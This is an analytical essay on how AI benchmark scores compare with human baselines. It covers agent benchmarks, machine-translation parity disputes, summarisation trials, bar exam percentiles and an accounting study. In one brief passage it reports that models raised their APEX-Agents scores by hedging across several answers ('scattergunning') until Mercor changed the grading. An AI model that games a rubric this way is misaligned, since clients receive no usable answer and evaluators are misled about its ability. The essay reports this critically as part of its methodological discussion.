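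The type of output required also helps explain why the top scores in February 2026 ranged from 4% on the Remote Labor Index to 74% on GDPval. AI systems were much better at producing text than video or 3D models, and the index consists mostly of visual or audio work.

### Work that none of the tasks cover

Before building APEX-Agents, Mercor surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who said the core activities of their jobs took up 47% of their time. The rest went on things like administration, communication, meetings and learning. Mercor used the core activities to guide the choice of tasks, so even a perfect score would leave about half of these people's working time untested.

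GDPval has a similar gap. Patwardhan and colleagues left out physical work and tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal information, proprietary software or communication between people. Those exclusions would cover most of the working day of the secretary who takes the minutes in a small firm.

Combining benchmarks still leaves large gaps. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to a US government list of occupations and their tasks. It counts 208 of 923 occupations and 924 of 18,797 tasks (about 5%) as covered. Coverage is highest in computing and mathematics, at 29 of 36 occupations, and much lower among healthcare practitioners, at 12 of 89.

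The map includes only public agent benchmarks that models haven't already mastered, so some of the work it shows as uncovered may have tests elsewhere. Mercor also sells the kind of tasks that would fill the gaps. But the overall picture is hard to dispute, since no one can test a hip examination from a desk the way they can test a spreadsheet.

### When the set-up holds the model back

Researchers call it *under-elicitation* when a weak scaffold keeps a model from doing its best work. Brand and Burnham suspected this on all three benchmarks they examined. On the Remote Labor Index, one set-up used a Linux desktop that couldn't run Photoshop, so the model had to use free alternatives. Another strongly encouraged the model to make videos with a particular generator that was bad at rendering text, so a model could plan a good advertisement and still fail because the generator misspelled the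 client's name.

They complained that APEX-Agents gave the model 79 specialised tools, for jobs as small as editing a document's footer. They thought a model would do better by writing its own code. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on all 480 tasks. It gave the same models either 20 specialised tools, a *shell* (a command line where the model can write and run its own programs), or both.

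Claude Opus 4.8 passed 24.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 23.3% with only the specialised tools. They passed 30.0% and 28.3% with only the shell, and 29.8% and 29.6% with both. So adding a shell raised the pass rate, and then removing the specialised tools barely changed it. Opus 4.8 used roughly half as many tokens with the shell alone as with both.

These results only partly support Brand and Burnham. The original APEX-Agents set-up already let models run code, so it most resembles the version with both, and Mak and colleagues found little benefit from simplifying that version. However, 20 tools cause less confusion than 79. The effect was also much larger on 174 tasks at a simulated software company, where switching from specialised tools to the shell raised Opus 4.8's pass rate from 24.1% to 50.6%. Mak and colleagues had built those specialised tools themselves, so a better set might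 have narrowed the gap.

A few paragraphs of advice can sometimes raise a model's score. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that more than half of the PDFs GPT-5 made for GDPval contained stray black squares, so they wrote instructions telling it to turn its documents into images and look at them before submitting. The squares disappeared, and human graders preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often. Its original score had therefore depended partly on whether it had been told to check its work.

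### How much of the rise came from better models

The set-up matters most when comparing scores from different dates. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, or from 6 of the 240 projects to 38. (The July figure was first reported as 16.1%, when only 218 projects had been run.) The team changed much of the set-up between those dates.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
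|---|---|---|
| Time per project | One hour by default in the team's own desktop set-up | Up to 24 hours |
| Software | Little relevant software installed | More than 30 professional applications |
| Spending | $2.34 on average, never above $30 | Up to $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5 |
| Checking | No separate critic | A second agent criticises the work, and the first revises it |

These changes address some of the early agents' failures. When Mazeika and colleagues sorted the failures, they found incomplete work in 35.7% of the deliverables and corrupted files in 17.6%. An agent with more time and a critic who opens the files should make fewer such mistakes. The most common problem was poor quality, at 45.6%, and extra time may help less if an agent can't tell a good drawing from a bad one.

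Two other results suggest that the set-up doesn't explain everything. The team told Brand and Burnham that it had already installed more software and considerably extended the time limit before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. In July, the Center for AI Safety ran Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 in the same scaffold with the same kind of critic. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Fable 5 had a larger budget, but mainly because its tokens cost more.

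If the new set-up accounts for the entire rise from 2.5% to Opus 4.8's 8.3%, it contributed 5.8 of the 13.3 points, and the better model contributed the other 7.5. This is a rough estimate, because a strong model may get more out of a good set-up than a weak one does. For example, criticism is of little use to an agent that can't act on it. Running the October models in the July set-up would have been the obvious check, but the Center compared new models in the new set-up with old models in the old one. Better models probably account for at least half of the rise, and the rest is uncertain.

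Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% in November corresponds to 99 of the 240 projects. That figure comes from Anthropic, so anyone measuring the gain since July should first check that the time, budget and scaffold were the same both times.

The scores on APEX-Agents are even harder to compare because Mercor replaced the test between February and late September 2026. The best score in February was 30%. In late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, give or take 4.7 points. *APEX-Agents 1.1* contains 240 tasks in 31 simulated projects, down from 480 tasks in 33 projects in the original. Mercor (2026) reported on 8 September that it had also changed the task instructions, the tools and the simulated workplaces.

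One of the changes made the test stricter by no longer rewarding heavy hedging, which Mercor calls "scattergunning". Mercor had found in July that models were raising their scores this way. A model that gives a client three possible valuations is more likely to include the right one, but the client still doesn't know what the company is worth. Clearer instructions and better tools would instead raise scores, and the effect of halving the number of tasks depends on which ones Mercor dropped.

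Mak and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 on the original 480 tasks and got 30.0%, the same as the older Opus 4.6 had scored in February. They used default reasoning settings, whereas leaderboards usually use higher ones, so Opus 4.8 might have scored higher with more reasoning. Still, the result is a good reason not to describe the difference between 30% and 75.5% as 45 points of progress. Comparisons within the new version are safer, and there the best score has risen from 68.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 at launch to 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Mercor's *APEX newsletter*.

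Scores should be compared only after checking that they measure the same thing. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* distinguishes the share of tasks a model passes in full from the average share of criteria it meets. In January, Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.0% on the first measure and 39.5% on the second. Someone who compared the first score with the second from a later date could report a 15.5-point improvement in a model that hadn't changed.

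Practice on similar tasks can raise scores too. Mercor (2026) trained two open models on 1,928 tasks like those in the APEX-Agents benchmark, but kept the benchmark's own tasks out of the training. Both models then scored higher on the benchmark. They did improve, as a student does by working through past papers, but the benchmark doesn't measure how far that improvement extends to banking or legal work that doesn't resemble its tasks.

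GDPval scores, which count wins and ties against a human expert, rose from 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 in September 2025 to 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026. Newer results may come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It uses only the public tasks, and an AI judge compares each model's work with that of other models. Because GDPval-AA includes no human work, a record score on it can't be read as an improvement on the 74%.

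### Reading a benchmark's task set

A reader with half an hour can find most of these problems:

1. Read a few tasks before looking at the scores. GDPval has 220 public tasks and the Remote Labor Index has 10. Ask someone who does the job whether they look like a normal week's work.
2. Search the paper for "excluded" and "filtered". For each type of work left out, decide whether it would probably have raised or lowered the score.
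3. Find out whether the writers tried the tasks on AI models and kept or changed them because of the results. If they did, use the score to compare models and don't read it as a share of the work.
4. List what the model received that an employee would have had to find. Then list what an employee would have had that the model lacked, such as a colleague to ask.
5. Look for the median time as well as the mean, and check whether anybody measured it. See what form the output took.
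6. Before subtracting an old score from a new one, check the benchmark's version, the number of tasks, the time and spending limits, the tools and the definition of the score.
7. Rewrite the headline so that it names the tasks. "AI can do 41% of remote work" becomes "Claude Fable 5.2 did at least as well as the original freelancer on about 99 of 240 mostly visual projects, working from a complete brief and without asking questions".

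## Translation and summarising: two tasks where the definition changed the verdict

In March 2018, researchers at Microsoft reported that their software translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. By August, two university teams had asked people to judge the same translations in a different way and found that the human translators did better. A change in the software therefore can't explain the disagreement.

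### Microsoft's test

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for a system's translations and their scores for human translations. This means that any difference is no larger than chance would usually produce.

The test sentences came from the test set of WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a yearly contest for translation systems. Bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online, saw one Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translations 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings for each. Google Translate averaged 54.1.

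The test was careful, given the definition it used. The team repeated it with other samples of sentences, included deliberately spoiled translations to catch inattentive workers, and released the data, which made the later studies possible. They also warned that the result might not hold for other languages or subjects, and that the system still made mistakes.

A second set of human translations, which came with the conference's test set, averaged only 62.1. So the machine tied with one group of human translators and clearly beat another.

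### Sentences or whole articles

The crowd workers rated sentences one at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that this hid some of the machine's mistakes. They hired professional translators, with nearly 14 years' experience on average, to choose between the Microsoft translation and the human one, for either a single sentence or a whole article. Four had the Chinese original and judged which version conveyed its meaning better. Four others saw only the English and picked the better-written version.

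When the translators judged the meaning of single sentences, they preferred the machine translation 50% of the time and the human one 41%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the human translation 52% of the time and the machine one 37%, a statistically significant difference.

One article was about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The software called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who reads only one sentence may well accept the name in it, but someone who reads the whole article could think it was about three different apps. The software translated each sentence separately, so it couldn't keep the name consistent.

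The study was small, and the translators agreed with one another only a little more often than by chance. Of the four who judged meaning, one preferred the machine's articles, by 26 to 24, and the other three preferred the human's.

The result also depended on what the translators were asked. Those who saw only the English preferred the human version by 51% to 32%, even for single sentences. Läubli and colleagues hadn't expected this, because fluent English was supposed to be the strength of such systems. They suggest that the translators who also saw the Chinese, mostly native Chinese speakers, may have liked the machine's more literal wording.

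### Chinese articles that began in English

About half of the Chinese sentences in the test set were originally written in English. The contest's organisers had translated them into Chinese, and Microsoft's software then translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so translating it is probably easier than translating what a Chinese journalist wrote.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) had two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology rank three translations: the human one, Microsoft's and Google's. The rankers went through up to 49 articles in order, sentence by sentence, and could see the sentences before and after the one they were ranking. A statistical method then turned the rankings into scores, of which only the differences are meaningful.

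For articles originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's scored 1.20, a significant difference. For articles originally written in English, Microsoft's scored slightly higher, 1.06 to 0.77, but that difference could be chance.

Toral and colleagues then reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings using only the sentences originally written in Chinese. The human translations had scored significantly higher than the machine translations on those sentences, even though crowd workers had rated them one sentence at a time.

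| Study | What changed | Result before the change | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Läubli and colleagues, judging meaning | Single sentences to whole articles | Machine preferred, 50% to 41% (could be chance) | Human preferred, 52% to 37% |
| Läubli and colleagues, single sentences | Judging the meaning to judging the English | Machine preferred, 50% to 41% (could be chance) | Human preferred, 51% to 32% |
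| Toral and colleagues, all judges | Articles that began in English to articles that began in Chinese | Machine 1.06, human 0.77 (could be chance) | Human 1.94, machine 1.20 |
| Toral and colleagues, Chinese articles | Researchers as judges to professional translators | Human 1.32, machine 0.94 (could be chance) | Human 2.25, machine 1.20 |

Hiring professional judges wasn't always enough to change the verdict. Läubli and colleagues used professionals, and only articles originally written in Chinese, but still found no clear difference in how well human and machine translations of single sentences conveyed the meaning. This seems to conflict with what Toral and colleagues found in Microsoft's ratings. But Läubli and colleagues had only 208 judgements of that kind, so they could have missed a small advantage for the human translations.

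Toral and colleagues had only five judges, and both teams studied one language direction. Toral and colleagues also found errors in the human translations, such as "take a look of", and suspected that some of the text was badly corrected machine output. Better human translations would probably have widened the gap.

The changes brought the test closer to Microsoft's own claim, which was about translating news from Chinese. This weakens any complaint that the critics unfairly changed the standard. People read news as articles, and newspapers have little reason to translate an English story back into English.

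### Machine translation since then

WMT has since adopted most of what the critics asked for. In its 2025 contest, none of the source texts was itself a translation, the judges were shown documents rather than isolated sentences, and the organisers picked difficult material where they had enough to choose from. For most languages, the judges marked the errors in each translation and then scored it out of 100.

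In the 2025 WMT translation contest, human translations finished in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well as the human translators in ten. In the previous year's contest, human translations were in the top group for seven of 11 pairs (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The languages and texts differed between the two years, so the results give only a rough idea of the trend.

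The results vary widely by language. From English into Russian, Gemini scored 83.4 out of 100 and the human translation 70.5. Into Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 and Gemini 77.6. Into Maasai, a language spoken in Kenya, Gemini scored 9.8 and the human translation 9.6. On this test, it would be true that Gemini translates into Maasai "as well as a human", but the organisers call the Maasai translations largely unusable, so that claim wouldn't help anyone who needs a translation.

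The 2025 contest didn't include Chinese to English, so it can't settle the original dispute for newer systems. But the objections from 2018 don't apply to the machines' success in the other languages, because the newer systems did well on whole documents that were originally in the source language.

The results still depend on what people want from a translation. The human translators were professionals, but their work wasn't necessarily checked the way a sworn legal translation or a published novel would be. Fiction got the highest scores of any type of text, which surprised the organisers. They suggest that a judge who looks for errors may give high marks to an error-free translation that loses the author's voice. A publisher would probably reject such a translation.

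One researcher tested part of this worry by going through 40 of the Serbian documents again and marking especially natural phrasing as well as errors. Such phrasing made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's. Gemini still came out ahead overall because it made fewer errors.

For 2026, the organisers made the task broader. WMT (2026) said it was considering glossaries, formal and informal address, and file formats for the test, and that failing to follow the instructions supplied with a text would count as an error. A translation that would have been faultless in 2025 could therefore lose marks for addressing a customer too casually. The organisers published their findings in October 2026, so the 2025 standings may be out of date.

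"Human translation" can also mean either correcting a machine's translation or translating from scratch. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automated judge ranked the 2026 entries. The corrected translations had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while those done from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected translations may be more polished, or the judge may favour wording that stays close to the original. The paper leaves that question to human judges.

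Kocmi told Slator, a publication that covers the translation industry, that claims of human parity are unreliable and that human evaluations need better design.

### Two verdicts on summarising

For summarising, the best-known results differ in the model as well as the task, so it is harder to work out why they disagree.

*Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) compared summaries by language models with summaries by people and by older, specially trained systems. It covered single news stories, groups of news stories, dialogue, computer code, and texts to be summarised in another language. The evaluators significantly preferred the language models' summaries, which also contained fewer factual errors.

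The paper's title overstates its argument. The paper reviewed 100 recent articles on summarising, about 70% of which mainly proposed a new method and tested it on standard datasets. It questioned whether such work was still needed, but said researchers still had to find better human summaries for comparison and design summaries for particular uses.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), a financial regulator, had Amazon Web Services run a summarising trial in January and February 2024, according to an ASIC account quoted by interest.co.nz. The trial used a sample of public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. ASIC had a particular use in mind for the summaries, which had to pick out, among other things, references to ASIC and recommendations on how to regulate conflicts of interest.

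Reviewers scored the summaries without being told which ones came from a model. The staff's summaries got 81% of the marks and those of Meta's Llama2-70B got 47%, Futurism reports. But three of the five reviewers said they had guessed that they were reading AI output, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, and that could have made them harsher.

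The reviewers complained that the model missed emphasis and context, left out relevant information and made some mistakes. They thought its summaries might even create work, because staff would have to check them against the submissions. A summary is supposed to save someone from reading the original, so even a well-written one fails if its reader has to check it line by line.

The site interest.co.nz repeated another outlet's headline, "Worse than humans in every way". The staff won on every criterion, but the trial tested only one model. According to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*, Amazon said that other models might perform differently and that promising ones had come out during the trial.

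### Separating the task from the model

These two studies used different documents, people and questions, and probably models of different ability, so comparing their headline results can't show which of these differences mattered.

Comparing scores within the ASIC trial is more informative, because the model and the documents stay the same. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* reports that the model got 10 out of 15 for coherence and consistency, close to the staff's 12, but only 5 out of 15 for finding the recommendations on conflicts of interest. If ASIC had asked only for a short, coherent text, the model would have looked nearly as good as the staff.

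To find out how much was due to a weak model, we need results from stronger ones. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, all far more capable than Llama2-70B. The texts included long Chinese fiction, science articles, news, recorded academic talks and European Union laws in 24 languages. Three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and ranked the human and AI summaries, without knowing which was which.

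The human summaries ranked above each model's 66% to 90% of the time. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on the amount of useful information and on faithfulness to the source. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries on coherence. When Liu and colleagues had people write new summaries that no model could have seen in training, the human lead on information and faithfulness grew.

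Some of the ASIC reviewers' complaints therefore still applied in 2026. The summaries left out important points and contained mistakes, especially in statements that required reasoning or combining information from several places. Awkward writing was mostly no longer a problem. We can't tell from the study how large the remaining gap would be on ASIC's submissions, and newer models are already in use.

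Liu and colleagues think that earlier studies overrated the models partly because they asked judges for a single overall preference, which lets smooth prose make up for missing content. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own crowd workers also gave overall rankings and put the human summaries first. The human summaries may also have been better than those in the earlier studies. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier study in which judges rated models' news summaries as broadly comparable to new ones by freelance writers, not better.

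### When an added fact counts as an error

People also disagree about what makes a summary accurate. Suppose a science writer summarises a paper on CRISPR and adds that CRISPR is a tool for editing genes, which the paper never explains. Most readers will be glad of the explanation, and it is fine if a summary only has to be true, but it counts as an invention if a summary may contain only what is in the source.

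Liu and colleagues scored the summaries under both rules. The human summaries of science articles scored below the models' average when checked against the source alone, but came out ahead when checked against outside knowledge as well. The instructions for those articles had invited explanations of technical terms, so the source-only rule penalised people for doing what the task asked. Liu and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring helps explain why earlier studies found models more factual than people.

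The strict rule is sometimes right. For example, minutes are wrong if the secretary adds a fact that nobody mentioned in the meeting, even if the fact is true. Which rule to use depends on what the summary is for. *Automatic summarising* argued in 1998 that researchers couldn't build useful systems without paying attention to a summary's purpose.

A summary can also mislead without adding any facts, by making a finding sound more general than it is. "The drug reduced pain in this group of patients" might become "the drug reduces pain". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. Most of the models overgeneralised even when told to be accurate. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the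 models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

A reader who wants to know roughly what a paper is about may not mind this, but it could badly mislead a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug, because her patient may be nothing like the people in the trial. The shorter version also reads more smoothly, so a judge who rates only the writing may prefer it.

Even the 2026 study asked people to rate summaries, not to use them. A regulator could test more directly whether summaries are useful by giving a current model the submissions and instructions that ASIC used. Some staff would then answer questions about the submissions using only the model's summaries, and others using only their colleagues' summaries. The regulator could count the wrong answers and, in a second round where staff could also look at the submissions, measure how long they spent checking.

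## Choosing the humans to compare with

Microsoft's 2018 translation software tied with one set of human translations and clearly beat another, so the result depended partly on who had translated. A tester who fills in the human group on a claim sheet faces the same problem, because the people may be novices, ordinary practitioners or leading experts, and the human score may be their average or the best individual score. They may work with or without colleagues, reference books, AI and enough time, and they may or may not earn more for better work.

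### One bar exam score, four percentiles

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) took the same score, 298 out of 400, and examined who those test takers were.

OpenAI gave no source for the percentile, but it roughly matches a chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with three other groups.

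| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates, because the exam's organisers don't publish percentiles. Martínez assumed that first-time scores follow a bell curve, took its average from official data and worked out its spread from the pass rate in New York. On that curve, about 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4 and about 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. That leaves 69% who pass, of whom 31 percentage points' worth score below GPT-4, and 31 ÷ 69 is 45%. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but its own conversion chart has that as the figure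 for a score of 300.)

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the bar exam rejected Martínez's conclusion. The essay percentiles are the least reliable, because the people who marked GPT-4's essays weren't trained bar examiners and didn't use the official marking guidelines. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score.

Which row to use depends on the claim. "GPT-4 could pass the bar exam" doesn't need a percentile, since its score of 298 is well above 270. For a law firm wondering whether GPT-4 could draft documents as well as its lawyers, the bottom row is the most relevant, mainly for the essays. Hardly anyone was interested in the comparison in the February row.

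### Students, experts and the average adult

Hughes and Alexander (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, used an undergraduate standard. They adapted an assignment from the University of Toronto in which students choose a public dataset from the city, clean it, analyse it and write a short paper. Two experts marked 40 student projects out of 45, and Hughes and Alexander used the results to develop an automated judge. Seven models then produced five projects each.

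Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 85% and GPT-5.2 averaged 82%, both just above the 80% that separates a B+ from an A-. Gemini 3 Flash was just below it at 78%, and the much older GPT-4o got 32%. Hughes and Alexander conclude that the best models do about as well as a good undergraduate. That is reasonable, but with five projects per model, the order of the top three could easily change.

Hughes and Alexander also say that models could approximate entry-level data scientists on routine tasks, but they didn't test any data scientists. Their marking scheme was written for coursework. It gives two points for a title and one for avoiding words such as "crucial", so a model can gain marks in ways that an employer wouldn't care about. Claude Opus 4.6 got only 2.8 out of 4 for its abstracts, which have to convey the findings in a few lines. The models also had help, since Hughes and Alexander split the work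 into steps and gave the models only a handful of datasets to choose from. Perrett and colleagues compared a model with experts in data analysis, which is a much more demanding comparison.

Other researchers want to compare AI with people in general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use the whole world's population as the comparison group. They object that "human level" usually means the level of whichever people were easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers.

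Romero and colleagues convert the share of people who can answer a question, p, into a difficulty level, L = −log(p). With base-10 logarithms, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, and a question that 1% can answer is at level 2. This scale is clearer than "human level" because it gives a proportion of a named population. But nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to use the results of the people who took the test to estimate how everyone else would do.

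These general samples suit claims about general abilities, such as reasoning. They are little use for judging professional work, because a model that does accounts better than the average adult may still do them badly. An employer should compare the model with whoever would otherwise do the work. For the firm that needs minutes, this is the secretary, or an agency temp if she is leaving and the firm can't replace her.

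Safety evaluators may need two comparison groups, beginners and experts. If they worry that a model could help a beginner make a weapon, they need to know what beginners can do without the model and how close its advice comes to an expert's.

### The best of several people, with or without help

Testers also have to decide how to combine the results of several people. Suppose two experts each solve half of the tasks in a test, and whether one succeeds on a task is unrelated to whether the other does. If a task counts as solved when at least one expert solves it, the pair will solve 75% of the tasks, and five such experts will solve 97%. A model that solves 70% does better than any single expert but worse than either group.

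*TasteVal* (2026), which tests whether AI systems make good choices about research experiments, uses the best expert attempt on each task as its baseline. At least two experts try each task, so the baseline may combine the successes of several people and exceed the overall performance of any one of them. This is sensible for testing whether the model beats anything a good team would produce, but too strict for testing whether it matches a typical researcher.

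*AppSci-Bench* (2026) has AI build other AI agents for business tasks, and reports two human attempts separately. The AI did worse than the better human attempt on most tasks, and on three of them it beat neither attempt. Yet across all the tasks, neither side was consistently ahead. A summary of these results could accurately say either that the AI trails skilled people or that it is roughly level with them. The AI's score is also the average of three successful builds, so the comparison leaves out its failed ones.

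The people in that study could use Claude Opus 4.8 as a coding assistant, so the study compares AI working alone with people working with AI. This is the comparison a firm needs if its staff already use such tools, but it is the wrong one for measuring how much of the skill belongs to the person.

Banning tools can make the human score unrealistically low. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that in one comparison, which used diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the doctors were generalists who couldn't search for information. A generalist with a baffling case would normally look things up or call a specialist.

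| | Who the people were | Help and time | Human standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and Alexander | Upper-year undergraduates | Marking scheme and past examples | Grade boundary of 80% |
| *AppSci-Bench* | Two people per task, neither of whom wrote it | AI coding assistant, a simulated client to question, about four hours | Each attempt separately |
| *TasteVal* | At least two per task, from a pool of 24 experienced researchers | 4–16 paid hours of reading beforehand; AI wrote code but couldn't help design experiments or interpret results | Best attempt on each task |
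| Barton | Licensed accountants | No AI and no colleagues | Average |

### What testers should report about the people

In a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kevin Wei and colleagues drew up a checklist for human baselines and used it to review 115 of them. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, cite the review as evidence that many baselines rely on a few people or on whoever was easy to recruit, test people and models on different questions, or give no estimate of uncertainty. Cowley, Natter and colleagues had already complained in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022) that the field lacked a standard way to measure human performance.

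*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, draws on the advice of Wei and colleagues. Its requirements for human baselines would suit tests of office work equally well. Testers should report:

- how many people took part, what qualified them and how the testers recruited them
- how long they had, how long they took, and which tools and sources they could use
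- what reason they had to try hard, such as a bonus for good work
- any differences between the test the people took and the test the model took
- the human score, with a margin of error

"Expert" alone is too vague a description of the comparison group. In a made-up example in *STREAM*, microbiologists average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivering them. A model that scored 65% on both topics would do worse than these experts on modification and better on delivery.

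Wei and colleagues recommend a *power calculation*, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Suppose that accountants' scores typically vary by about 25 points around their average. With 12 accountants, the margin of error on the average is about 16 points either way, and with 48 it is about 7. Twelve accountants are therefore enough to show that a model is 60 points ahead of the average accountant, but too few to show that the two are equally good.

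Testers who are short of money often give people only part of the test, which makes the scores harder to compare if that part is easier. They may also give people an interface designed for software. People who are paid the same for careless answers as for careful ones have little reason to check their work. In another made-up example, *STREAM* describes experts who earn $200 an hour plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score.

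Testers often work hard to get a model's best work, giving it better tools and repeated attempts. If they don't make a similar effort with the people, the human score will be too low. *STREAM* warns that this can make a model look more dangerous than it is. The same mistake in a study of office work exaggerates how suitable the model is for the job.

### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

Mercor set out to measure how much AI helps accountants. Barton explains that the models scored perfectly on their own, so a person could not improve on their results, and Mercor compared AI with unassisted accountants instead.

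The 12 licensed accountants had an average of about five and a half years' experience. They worked through four scenarios, simplified from tasks in Mercor's accounting benchmark, in which a company closes its books at the end of the month. They averaged 37%, with individual attempts scoring from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time.

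Barton also reports the cost per rubric criterion met. It was $10.35 for the accountants, based on the median American accountant's wage, and $0.21 for Opus 5, so the accountants cost 49 times as much. Part of that gap comes from the accountants' low scores, because their wages are divided among fewer met criteria. If they had met every criterion in the same time, the cost would have been about $3.80 per criterion, or 18 times the model's. A firm would also have to pay someone to check the model's tables, at least until it trusted them.

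The date when AI overtook the accountants depends on whether we compare it with their average or their best attempts. OpenAI's o3 passed their average in spring 2025. GPT-5 later scored about 69%, far above the average accountant but below the best human attempts. Opus 5 scored higher than every human attempt.

The gap is far too large to result from the small number of accountants, but the small number of tasks is a bigger problem. Twenty perfect attempts on four tasks show that Opus 5 does those four reliably, but they are much weaker evidence that it could do a fifth. A model that could master only half of all month-end tasks would still master four randomly chosen ones about one time in 16. These four weren't randomly chosen, and Mercor had simplified them. Mercor lists the best model at 71.5% on the full benchmark, which now has 100 tasks.

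Where the tasks come from also matters. According to *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), Mercor built the original benchmark from 599 candidate tasks, keeping those set in the companies where three leading models did worst. As with APEX-Agents, this probably lowered those models' scores. But the task writers had made the work hard by hiding realistic requirements in the files, and the accountants missed such requirements too.

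The requirements built on one another, so one overlooked number could ruin a whole answer. Suppose eight of the ten figures in a table depend on an invoice that the accountant missed. She would score 20%, even though her method is right throughout and a colleague who spotted the invoice could help her fix the table in a few minutes. One of the task authors told Mercor that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

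The accountants had no such colleague and no experience of the company. Opus 5 also lacked both, so the conditions were equal in a sense, but the accountants lost more because they normally rely on both. Benchek and colleagues also removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to ask for missing information or refuse to go on. They acknowledge that staff accountants constantly have to judge whether to ask a question or make an assumption.

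The task authors expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one about 55%. The average was 37%, between the two, which is roughly where you might expect people with five and a half years' experience to score, even though Mercor calls them junior. This makes it less likely that Mercor hired unusually weak accountants. It also means the task authors knew that most accountants would fail their test.

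Other accountants did far better on the harder, original tasks. As a quality check, Benchek and colleagues gave 20 of these tasks to independent experts who had never seen them and had only the instructions and the company's files. The experts' answers differed from the official ones on 3 of 276 criteria, for a score of about 99%. The best model in the paper, Claude Fable 5, averaged 56.4% on the full set of 160 tasks.

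In the same company's accounting tests, AI scored far above one group of professionals and far below another. The tests used different models and different versions of the tasks. The experts may also have had more experience, had more time or taken more care, since their job was to find faults in the tasks. Neither their 99% nor the other group's 37% should be treated as what accountants normally achieve. A better study would give both groups and a current model the same tasks, with the same amount of time and a bonus for accuracy.

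Mercor sells data for testing and training AI, so it gains if people believe that AI can learn professional work from such data. Fortune (2026) describes Mercor's business as hastening the replacement of people with AI. But Barton volunteers most of the study's weaknesses, including the authors' low expectations, and says that Mercor considered not publishing the results in case people misread them. The evidence is good for the narrow claim that Opus 5 was faster and more accurate on these four tasks than any of the 12 accountants working alone.

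### Demanding what most professionals can't do

In July 2026, the best model on the full accounting benchmark met every criterion on its first attempt in only 9.5% of tasks. Benchek and colleagues conclude that an agent that is usually but not reliably correct can't yet close a company's books without supervision. But the 12 accountants averaged 37% on easier versions, so they couldn't have met that standard either, and one could reasonably ask why a model should have to.

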